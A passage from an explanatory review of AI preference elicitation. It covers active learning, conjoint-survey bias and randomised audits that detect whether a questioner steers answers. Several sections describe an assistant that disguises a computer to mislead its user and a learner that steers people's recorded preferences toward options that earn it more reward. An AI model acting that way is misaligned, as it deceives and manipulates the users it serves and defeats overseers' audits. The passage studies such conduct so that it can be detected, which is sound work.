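Liu and colleagues include information gain among the rules for deciding which comparisons to show annotators. Its main attraction is lower cost. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses its own uncertainty to select which replies to annotate. The system matched or beat fixed datasets with as little as a sixth of the annotated data.

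Researchers disagree about which pairs are most useful. Two of the selection methods that Melikidze and colleagues tested favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, because these make good training examples. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead selects near-ties, because they are the most ambiguous, to learn an accurate reward model from few labels. On Bıyık and colleagues' account, a pair can look like a near-tie either because the learner doesn't know which reply the person prefers, so an answer teaches it a lot, or because the person hardly prefers either, so an answer teaches it very little.

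The display also has the most influence when two replies are nearly tied. A position advantage of 0.10, the largest that the data of Wang and colleagues suggest, raises a reply's share of votes from 50% to 52.5% if the two replies are equally good. If the reply leads by three points, the same advantage raises its share only from 95.3% to 95.7%. A learner that seeks out near-ties therefore gets many of its answers from comparisons that placement and formatting can easily decide.

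Letting the learner choose its questions may help less than it seems to. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared active selection with random selection, using modern language models and equal budgets, and found random selection hard to beat. If that holds, designers can draw pairs at random instead of letting the learner choose them, and lose little.

Another option is to let people choose the questions. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built an interface that shows users all of a simulated robot's sampled behaviours. An algorithm suggests which groups to compare, but users can ignore it and pick their own. Experts recorded 86.7% more preferences with this interface than with ordinary pairwise comparisons. Much of that gain probably came from judging whole groups at once, so it doesn't show that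 people choose better questions than the algorithm does.

### Surveys that adapt to earlier answers

Market researchers have argued for two decades about whether adaptive questions distort what they measure. In conjoint analysis, people compare products with different combinations of features, and researchers use the answers to estimate how much people value each feature. A popular program, adaptive conjoint analysis, uses a person's earlier answers to select two products that the person should value almost equally. The person then says how strongly they prefer one over the other.

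In *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, Hauser and Toubia (2005) showed that choosing questions based on earlier answers can make features look more valuable than they are, even if people's answers are right on average. For example, suppose someone shopping for a laptop bag values a padded strap at $60 and an extra pocket at $50. The program asks how much more the strap is worth than the pocket, and the answer is equally likely to be $20 too high or $20 too low. The program then asks about the feature that now seems less valuable, and the person gives its exact value.

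| Answer about the strap | Next question | Estimate for the strap | Estimate for the pocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth $30 more | Pocket | $80 | $50 |
| Worth $10 less | Strap | $60 | $70 |
| Average | | $70 | $60 |

Both estimates average $10 too high, which is 17% for the strap and 20% for the pocket. If the program always asked about the pocket next, both averages would be correct. The bias arises because the error in one answer determines the next question.

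Hauser and Toubia compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize. Similarly, the pair that looks most balanced is usually less balanced than it looks. In a simulation with 1,000 respondents and ten features, adaptive questions produced estimates 11–18% too high, with the largest percentage error for the least valuable feature. The bias disappeared when they kept the same questions but drew new errors for the answers.

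The researchers describe the practical effect as modest, though it can matter in close decisions. In their simulation, buyers valued a feature at $150, but the estimate, converted into dollars, was $142. A company that could add the feature for $145 would wrongly leave it out. In real data on laptop bags, adaptive questions put the value of a handle at about $28, compared with $16 from fixed questions. But different people answered the two sets, so that comparison is only suggestive.

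Qing Liu, Thomas Otter and Greg Allenby replied in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* (2007) that researchers can ignore the way a program selected its questions once they have the data. They rely on the likelihood principle, which holds that everything the data reveal about an unknown quantity is in the likelihood, meaning the probability of the data under each possible value of that quantity. Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, extend the argument to recommender systems and to surveys in which people choose between options. The probability of a whole interview is a product:

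P(a₀ | q₀, θ) · P(q₁ | a₀, q₀) · P(a₁ | q₁, θ) · …

The middle term is the probability of the next question, and it doesn't contain θ. Two people who have given the same answers so far have the same chance of getting each possible next question, whatever their preferences. The term therefore cancels out when the learner compares possible preferences.

This argument explains what went wrong in an earlier example, in which a learner accepts an "X" at once but asks the neutral question again after a "Y" and keeps only the second answer. If the learner applies Bayes' rule only to the answers it keeps, its average belief in X rises from 0.5 to about 0.6. If it uses every answer, its belief becomes 0.8 after an "X", 0.5 after a "Y" then an "X", and about 0.06 after two "Y"s. These cases occur 50%, 16% and 34% of the time, so its average belief stays at 0.5. The bias came from discarding the first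 answer, not from asking again.

Danaf and colleagues stress that the analysis must include every answer that influenced a later question. They point out that Hauser and Toubia left out people's opening statements about how much each feature matters, which the program uses to select its comparisons. Sawtooth Software (2008), the company that sells the program, reports that Otter found something similar in a newer kind of adaptive survey. When he discarded the answers from its early stages, the estimates became inconsistent, meaning more data would not necessarily bring them closer to the truth.

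The two sides disagree partly because likelihood methods are meant to give estimates that approach the truth as answers accumulate, whereas Hauser and Toubia ask whether the estimates are right on average after a short interview. With no other information about the shopper, a likelihood analysis of the two answers about the bag gives the same inflated averages. A learner with a correct prior would still be right on average across all shoppers, though not for each kind of shopper. An assistant that asks only two questions depends heavily on that prior.

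The likelihood principle also assumes a correct response model. When updating on an answer, the learner can ignore the rule that selected the question, but it still has to account for how the wording affects the answer. The winner's curse can make errors in this model more harmful, because a learner that estimates the information gain of a hundred wordings and picks the highest will tend to pick one it has overestimated. It can easily overestimate a wording by overlooking how a loaded phrase sways answers.

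### Misleading the person in order to learn

In the cases so far, the learner misled itself. In the earlier example from Emmons and colleagues, the assistant misleads the user, even though it shares her goals. It disguises an ordinary computer as a graphics machine to learn which kind of computer to pick for her later job.

In the formal version, the user's first job is worth 1 point on her preferred machine, and the later job, for which the assistant chooses, is worth 10. If all combinations of preferences are equally likely, an honest display gets her the first point, but the assistant has to guess about the later job, so the total averages 6. With the false display, she gets her preferred brand of processor only about half the time, but the assistant gets the later job right, so the average rises to about 10.5.

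If the user always picks what she prefers, either display reveals one bit, so information gain alone gives the assistant no reason to fake the choice. It does so because of the value of the later job. But people make more mistakes when they care less about the difference between the options. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a choice reveals only 0.16 bits about which option someone prefers if the options are one point apart, but 0.72 bits if they are three points apart. A learner that only maximised information gain would then also fake the choice, because the formula has no term for whether the options exist.

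Emmons and colleagues prove that the best joint strategy in such a game requires either interference by the assistant or a user who doesn't "act naively". A user acts naively if she picks what is best for the current job whenever her choice has no further effect on the world. She could instead use a code, choosing the first machine to signal that she likes graphics machines and the second to signal that she doesn't. This would work as well as the false display, but hardly anyone would do it without agreeing on the code beforehand.

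The result still holds if the assistant can send her messages but she can't reply, so free messaging would make the fake choice unnecessary only if it let her answer.

They prefer the word "interference" to "deception" because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. If she knows that it sometimes disguises machines, she will be less sure what she is looking at but won't be fooled. Most users of a real assistant, however, wouldn't know its policy and would believe the display.

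An assistant may also hide information when it isn't trying to learn anything. In the earlier example of the two settings, concealing how much better one of them was raised the user's average slightly, from 3.86 points to 3.93. This advantage depends on how error-prone the user is. Emmons and colleagues show that full details are at least as good for someone who chooses almost at random, if the details concern only this kind of choice. However, in their simulation of a different task, choosing among five products, the assistant did best with an almost random user by hiding four of the products, which amounts to choosing for her. An assistant that underestimated its user's judgement would therefore hide too much. When the assistant knew nothing about the products that the user didn't, hiding any of them only lowered the average result.

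### Where learning, reward and honesty conflict

Reducing uncertainty, earning reward and being honest with the respondent are separate aims. With the usual stakes for plans X and Y, a learner that uses the neutral wording learns more and serves people better. But a learner may sometimes have to ask the less informative question to serve people well.

Suppose X is worth 50 points to someone who favours X, and Y is worth 10 to someone who favours Y. The learner should book Y only if it is more than 83% sure that the person favours Y. An answer of "Y" to the neutral question makes it 80% sure, so it would book X whatever the answer, and people would average 25 points. An answer of "Y" to the loaded question makes it 89% sure, so it can book Y, which raises the average to 25.75. In this case an honest learner with an accurate response model should ask the loaded question, although it yields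 only half as many bits.

If a learner has a correct prior, an accurate response model and all the answers, its choice of question can't shift its average belief, so the distortion in its record comes from errors that designers can try to fix. The conflict between learning and honesty is harder to remove, because a better response model can make it worse. For example, an assistant can learn more by disguising a computer if it can predict more accurately how the user will react.

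Designers could use the cost term of Bıyık and colleagues to penalise misleading questions. In the computer example, the penalty would have to exceed 4.5 points, or more if the later job were more valuable. A ban on false displays would work regardless of the job's value. Emmons and colleagues suggest a milder approach, in which assistants disclose when they interfere and users can override them.

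A ban might not prevent the assistant from getting the information it needs. Researchers who run conjoint surveys routinely ask people to choose between products that don't exist, without pretending that they do. The assistant could likewise ask which machine the user would pick if one of them were a graphics machine. This would take some of her time, and her answer might differ from the choice she would make in reality.

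## How to test whether a questioner is steering the answers

A ban on misleading questions works only if someone can detect when the learner breaks it. An experiment that randomly assigns people either the learner's questions or a different set is more reliable than reading transcripts. Transcripts are not enough because a question can look neutral and still produce the answer that benefits the learner. Pollsters and courts have long used randomized experiments to test questions, and with a few changes the method can test a questioner.

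### A randomised audit step by step

1. Assign a random share of people, say 5%, to a fixed questionnaire, or to a questioner that picks its wording, order and options at random. The learner questions everyone else as usual.
2. Log each question the learner asks, how it looked on the screen, and the probability with which the learner chose it.
3. Log how much the learner expected to score from each preference it might record, before the person answered.
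4. Compare the recorded preferences of the two groups.
5. Test whether the differences run towards preferences that are easier for the learner to satisfy.

Auditors should choose the comparisons in advance, since one in twenty will look significant by chance even if the learner isn't steering. Only the last step separates steering from the ordinary effects of wording, as these invented results illustrate.

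| Choice | Learner's extra score if it records the first option | First option recorded, fixed questionnaire | First option recorded, learner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X or plan Y | +10 | 50% | 61% | +11 points |
| Quiet or central hotel | 0 | 60% | 64% | +4 points |
| Train or plane | −10 | 40% | 33% | −7 points |

Although the average difference is less than three points, the record shifts towards whichever option gives the learner a higher score, by about 0.9 percentage points for each extra point. A real audit would need many more than three choices to rule out coincidence.

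Even a clear pattern could arise just because the learner asks better questions. Suppose 30% of people favour plan X and the rest favour plan Y. A fixed question that records 80% of people's preferences correctly will show 38% favouring X, while a learner's question that records 95% correctly will show 32%. If plan Y happened to be easier to satisfy, this improvement would look like steering.

Auditors can test for steering without finding a neutral wording by randomising which answer earns the learner a bonus. The learner gets the bonus for recording X in a random half of its conversations, and the same bonus for recording Y in the other half. If it records X more often when X earns the bonus, the bonus has affected the record, because nothing else differs systematically between the halves. The test only works if the learner takes the bonus into account when it chooses questions. If the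 learner picked up its habits during training, auditors would have to train two copies with opposite bonuses and compare them.

Auditors can also use the logged probabilities to check for steering without a separate group. Suppose the learner uses the loaded wording with 800 of 1,000 people and records X for 620 of them, then uses the neutral wording with the other 200 and records X for 100. To estimate what it would have recorded with the neutral wording throughout, auditors count each answer to that wording five times, because each person had a one-in-five chance of being given it. The estimate is 500 people, or 50%, instead of the 72% on record. The method also works when the learner matches wordings to people, if the log contains the probability it used for each person.

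The calculation fails if the learner never uses the neutral wording with some people, so designers would have to make it try every wording occasionally. It also works poorly for long conversations. If each of five questions has a one-in-five chance of matching the fixed questionnaire, only one conversation in 3,125 will match it throughout. Giving a separate group the fixed questionnaire avoids this problem.

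American courts use a similar comparison in deceptive advertising cases. *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), a chapter of a manual for US judges, describes a survey in which one group watches the disputed commercial and another watches a version without the disputed claim. If 40% of the first group and 8% of the second believe the claim, the commercial accounts for the 32-point difference. A leading question can't explain the difference, because both groups answered the same question.

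An audit of a questioner compares people questioned by the learner with people given a questionnaire. The two groups answer different questions, so their recorded answers can differ even if their preferences don't. To separate the two, auditors can ask everyone one further question, in the same words, some time after the learner or the questionnaire has finished. If the groups' records differ but their later answers don't, the learner distorted the answers without changing the preferences. If the later answers differ too, the learner probably changed what people want. The Ipsos experiment on National Service included no such question.

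### How many people an audit needs

Auditors usually plan for 80% power at 5% significance. They then have four chances in five of detecting a real shift of the chosen size, and one chance in twenty of a false alarm if there is no shift. For answers that would otherwise split evenly, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 3.92 / d²

where d is the shift as a fraction, so that five points is 0.05.

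| Shift from 50% | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,200 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 11 points (the two series of questions on National Service) | 320 |
| 20 points | 100 |
| 27.5 points (the loaded wording for plan X) | 50 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many people. A company with millions of users can easily detect a five-point shift, but an outside researcher who has to recruit people may not be able to. *Question order effects* (Höhne and Goerres, 2023) varied the order of two questions about political solidarity, one concerning Germany and the other Europe, for 874 members of a German online panel and found no effect. A survey of that size that splits people evenly and asks a yes-or-no question has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about nine and a half points, so it could easily miss a five-point shift.

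Testing with groups of unequal size takes more people in total. With 5% of people on the fixed questionnaire, detecting a five-point shift takes about 16,500 people, five times as many as with two equal groups. But only about 830 of them get the questionnaire, so far fewer people miss out on the learner's questions, which may well be better for most users.

Auditors who compare only averages can also miss a learner that steers just a few people, as the assistant did in Williams and colleagues' simulations. If a learner shifts the answers of 5% of its users by 20 points and leaves the rest alone, the average moves by one point, and detecting that change takes 39,200 people in each group. If auditors knew which users to look at, 100 in each group would be enough. They could find possible targets by running the learner on everyone's profile, including those in the fixed group, and noting who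 would get unusual questions.

### What the same person would have said otherwise

Comparing two groups shows how a wording changes the overall split, but much less about any individual. In the running example, 50% of people say "X" to the neutral wording and 77.5% to the loaded one. This could happen if only 27.5% of people would answer the two versions differently, all switching to X. It could also happen if 72.5% would answer differently, with 50% switching to X and 22.5% switching away from it. So if someone said "X" to the loaded question, the chance that they would have said "X" to the neutral one could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

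Under the counterfactual remedy, a learner records what people would have said on a default questionnaire, so it has to predict their answers. Auditors can compare these predictions with the answers of a group that actually took the questionnaire, but only on average.

To learn more about individuals, auditors can ask the same person both versions of a question, as in the consistency checks that Ghafouri and colleagues propose. This takes fewer people, because each serves as their own comparison. If 15% of people switch towards X and 10% switch away, about 780 people answering twice are enough to detect the five-point difference, compared with 3,140 split between two groups. Half of the people answering twice should see the loaded version first, so that auditors don't mistake an effect of answering twice for an effect of wording.

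When an auditor asks the same question in two wordings, people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would hide the effect of the wording. They may also guess what the auditor is comparing. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, cite a warning from other economists that people who see both versions may act out the pattern they think the researcher expects. Diamond and colleagues note that an interviewer who keeps asking nearly the same question can make the person think they haven't yet given the "right" answer. Asking everything twice can therefore influence the answers. Asking the two versions several weeks apart reduces this risk but gives people time to change their minds for other reasons.

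When a language model stands in for a person, auditors can clear its memory and ask again, which they can't do with a person. Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, had three sizes of Meta's Llama model classify 816 biomedical papers, then shuffled the options, moved them around, or asked which categories did not apply. Between 5% and 25% of the labels changed, fewer in the larger models. Such checks suit AI judges, but they are weak evidence of how people would respond to the same changes.

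### People who try to please the questioner

People sometimes give the answer they think the questioner wants. According to De Quidt and colleagues, the measured difference between two groups is then the true difference, plus the effect of trying to please in one group, minus the same effect in the other. If people try equally hard to please in both groups, the two effects cancel. Randomisation doesn't ensure this, because whatever differs between the groups may also change what people think the questioner wants.

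They illustrate this with a game in which someone decides how much of $10 to give to a stranger. Suppose a player would naturally give $4 whether or not the stranger knows about the decision. In one version the player senses that the researcher hopes for generosity and gives $5. In the other the player senses the opposite and gives nothing. The researcher reports a $5 effect of the stranger's knowledge, but all of it comes from the player trying to please the researcher.

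One test is to steer participants on purpose. Researchers tell some participants that they expect people to give, invest or work more than they normally would, and tell others that they expect less. If these hints are stronger than any the experiment already contains, what people would do without hints must lie between the two results. In one study of 11 standard tasks and about 19,000 participants, the gap between the two groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations. With a stronger hint, which told participants they would "do us a favor" by doing more or less, the gap averaged 0.6.

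If people split evenly on a yes/no question, an effect of 0.13 standard deviations shifts the answers by about 6.5 percentage points, and an effect of 0.6 shifts them by 30 points. The conversion is rough because most of the tasks used sliders and small sums of money. These effects suggest that vague guesses about what the questioner wants change answers modestly, while an open request can change them a lot.

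An audit could apply the method to both of its groups. Suppose the fixed questionnaire records X for 47% of people when they are given hints against X and 53% when they are given hints toward it, and the learner records X for 58% and 64%. The learner's effect, apart from any wish to please, then lies between 58 − 53 = 5 points and 64 − 47 = 17 points. Since this range excludes zero, the wish to please can't explain the whole difference.

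This works only if the auditors' hints are stronger than the learner's. That is reasonable to assume when the questioner is a researcher trying not to influence anyone, but doubtful when it is a learner that has tried thousands of phrasings and kept those that worked. The method also requires that people mostly go along with a hint instead of defying it, as de Quidt and colleagues found. And it covers only influence that works through people's wish to please the questioner, so an anchor or a well-placed word could still shift answers even if people have no idea what the questioner wants.

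### A test for question order

Psychologists have found a regularity in question-order effects that might help auditors distinguish these effects from other influences. In a September 1997 poll, Gallup asked half of the respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and then whether Al Gore was. It asked the other half about Gore first. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) gives the results for people who answered yes or no to both questions.

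| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| No to both | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| One yes and one no (second and third rows) | 22.1% | 22.5% |

The order clearly mattered. Gore's rating was 76% when people answered about him first and 67% when they answered about him second. But the share of people who gave one yes and one no was almost the same in both orders. Wang and Busemeyer call this the QQ equality, short for "quantum question":

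p(A yes, then B no) + p(A no, then B yes) = p(B yes, then A no) + p(B no, then A yes)

They derived the equality from the mathematics of quantum theory, in which measuring something changes its state. In their model, answering one question changes the state of mind from which a person answers the next. The equality then follows for any two questions, as long as only the first answer changes the context for the second. They don't claim that the brain is a quantum computer.

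A single poll is a weak test. With about 440 people in each question order, Gallup would probably have missed a difference of five points or less. But Inside Science's *Quantum Math Could Explain Irrational Reasoning* (2014) reports that the pattern held in 70 surveys and two experiments whenever the two questions were asked consecutively. It did not appear in a survey with a third question between them.

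It also failed in a poll about whether the disgraced baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. The share of mixed answers was 34% when the question about Rose came first and 19% when the one about Jackson did. Before each question, the interviewer explained what the player was accused of, so people had heard new information by the time they answered the second question, as well as having already answered the first.

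Auditors could therefore treat a failure of the equality as a sign that a questioner is doing more than changing the order of the questions, such as adding information between them. But satisfying the equality is no evidence that the questioner isn't steering the answers. The Clinton and Gore data satisfy it, yet a learner could have lowered Gore's rating by nine points just by asking about him second.

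Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, applied the test to a small language model, Qwen3-4B. Kang read the probability the model gave to each answer, rather than polling many respondents, and repeated the second question after each possible first answer. Five of 18 question pairs satisfied the equality to within two percentage points. These results mean little, though, because in 17 of the 18 pairs the model usually gave one answer a probability above 99%. Swapping the letters that stood for the two options changed the result for four of the 13 pairs that used letters.

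Kang also proves that the equality holds when people sometimes just repeat their first answer, so passing the test doesn't show that the quantum model is right. Suppose people would say yes to A half the time and to B 70% of the time, but with probability 0.2 they answer the second question the same way as the first. They then give one yes and one no 40% of the time in either order, while support for B falls from 70% when it comes first to 66% when it comes second.

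An audit that uses simulated people can miss steering if their answers are too certain. For example, a simulated traveller who answers "quiet" with 99.9% probability to every wording can't show the five-point shifts that real travellers might. Auditors should first check that the simulated answers vary about as much as human answers do.

### Detecting steering from behaviour

An auditor may have only a record of what people did and what rewards they received. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, proposes a way to find steering in such records. It appears as an abstract on the website of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, so it is more a proposal than an established method. George, Iyer and colleagues studied the kinds of task that Dezfouli and colleagues used for their adversary, including a choice between two squares that sometimes give a reward.

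George and colleagues fit a small neural network, with four internal units, to people's choices and find its fixed points, the leanings at which a simulated person would settle if the same thing kept happening. Under ordinary conditions, the fixed point for one option that is never rewarded was −0.24. Under the adversary it was +1.11, so people's leaning after repeated failure had changed sign. They suggest calculating this fixed point for each user and flagging anyone outside the natural range. They also report that people's earlier behaviour predicted who was susceptible, with a correlation of −0.60, which would help auditors decide whom to watch but would help a manipulator just as much.

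Auditors have to measure the natural range in people whom nobody is steering, so this method also needs something like the fixed group. If they flagged the most unusual 5% of ordinary behaviour, they would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million users who were not being steered. The published results concern rewards in simple laboratory tasks, and it is not known whether a conversation leaves a similar trace.

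### Referendum questions and survey evidence in court

Some institutions already vet questions written by people who have a stake in the answer. In Britain, the government usually writes the question for a referendum in which it favours one side. The *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000* requires the independent Electoral Commission to consider the wording and publish its views on whether voters will understand it.

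In 2015 the UK government proposed to ask "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers yes and no. The Electoral Commission (2015) tested the question in five focus groups and 89 interviews, and consulted campaigners and language experts. People understood the question, but some thought it was biased because it mentioned only remaining and because "yes" stood for the status quo. The Commission advised adding "or leave the European Union" and replacing yes and no with "Remain" and "Leave". The 2016 ballot paper used that wording.

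The Commission worried that people who lost the vote would see the result as unfair, though it did not find the original wording "significantly leading". Its interviews could uncover that perception and the reasons for it, but they were far too few to measure an effect on votes. Leave won by 51.9% to 48.1%, so a shift of two points would have reversed the result. Detecting a shift that small requires testing each wording on about 9,800 people.

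The Commission did not find a perfectly neutral question either. An LSE blog post, *The Electoral Commission's advice to Parliament about the wording of any referendum*, quotes the Commission's earlier finding that some perceived bias remained in every version that kept yes and no while making clear that Britain was already a member. In *The EU Referendum Bill raises important questions*, Renwick and Hazell thought that dropping yes and no could also have undesirable effects on the campaign.

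This kind of vetting is thorough but slow. Ipsos' *Referendum on Scottish Independence* describes testing a single question on 265 people. Nobody could do that for each of the thousands of phrasings a learner might generate. An independent body could vet a fixed list of questions that the learner must choose from, but the learner could still steer the answers by choosing which of them to ask.

Courts face a problem closer to rigged elicitation, because each side pays for a survey it hopes will support its case. Diamond and colleagues describe the precautions judges look for. Neither interviewers nor respondents should know who is paying or why. The order of the options should vary between respondents, and a control group should answer the same questions. The opposing side should be able to examine every question and answer.

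Two cases show how a survey can steer its answers. In a dispute over a shampoo commercial, respondents were asked how many brands each of 900 women had tried. Four of the five possible answers were greater than one, and 95% of respondents chose one of those four, although each woman had tried only one brand. Another survey gave the tar content of different cigarettes before asking people which they preferred, and they preferred the ones with less tar.

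Errors can also occur when answers are recorded. In a case about orange juice, an expert reported that 43% of respondents thought the advertisement showed freshly squeezed juice. The judge read the answers and counted no more than 15%. A learner has to interpret people's words in the same way whenever it turns free conversation into a recorded preference, so auditors have to keep the exact words alongside the record.

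Just as interviewers can be kept ignorant of the sponsor, developers could withhold the payoffs for each recorded preference from the part of a learner that chooses questions. A learner that planned its questions would then have no particular preference to steer towards. But if the developers kept training that part on the final score, the payoffs would again influence which questions it chose.

### Shared biases and lasting changes

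Comparing the two groups can't reveal a bias that they share. If the learner and the fixed questionnaire each add ten points to X, the difference between them is zero. This can easily happen when the company that trained the learner also writes the questionnaire, or trains the learner on answers to it. It can also happen gradually, if people in the fixed group read reviews by travellers whom the learner has steered. Randomising the payoff would still expose any part of the bias that depends on the learner's stake. To check for the rest, auditors could use several questionnaires written by people with opposing interests and see how much the verdict depends on the questionnaire.

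Changes in the preference itself are harder to judge. If people who talked to the learner still favour X a year later, while the fixed group remains evenly split, the audit has shown that the learner caused the change. The steered people's answers alone could not show this, because they are sincere and stable.

A new preference can be stable without suiting the person who holds it. Biechy and colleagues prove that someone with strong enough confirmation bias may settle on an inferior option and, with some probability, never leave it, because they read each failure as a success. Such a person would pass every later consistency check. An auditor could report that the learner had moved people towards the option that earned it more reward, and that they were content with that option. To say whether the learner had harmed them, the auditor would need some standard other than their answers.
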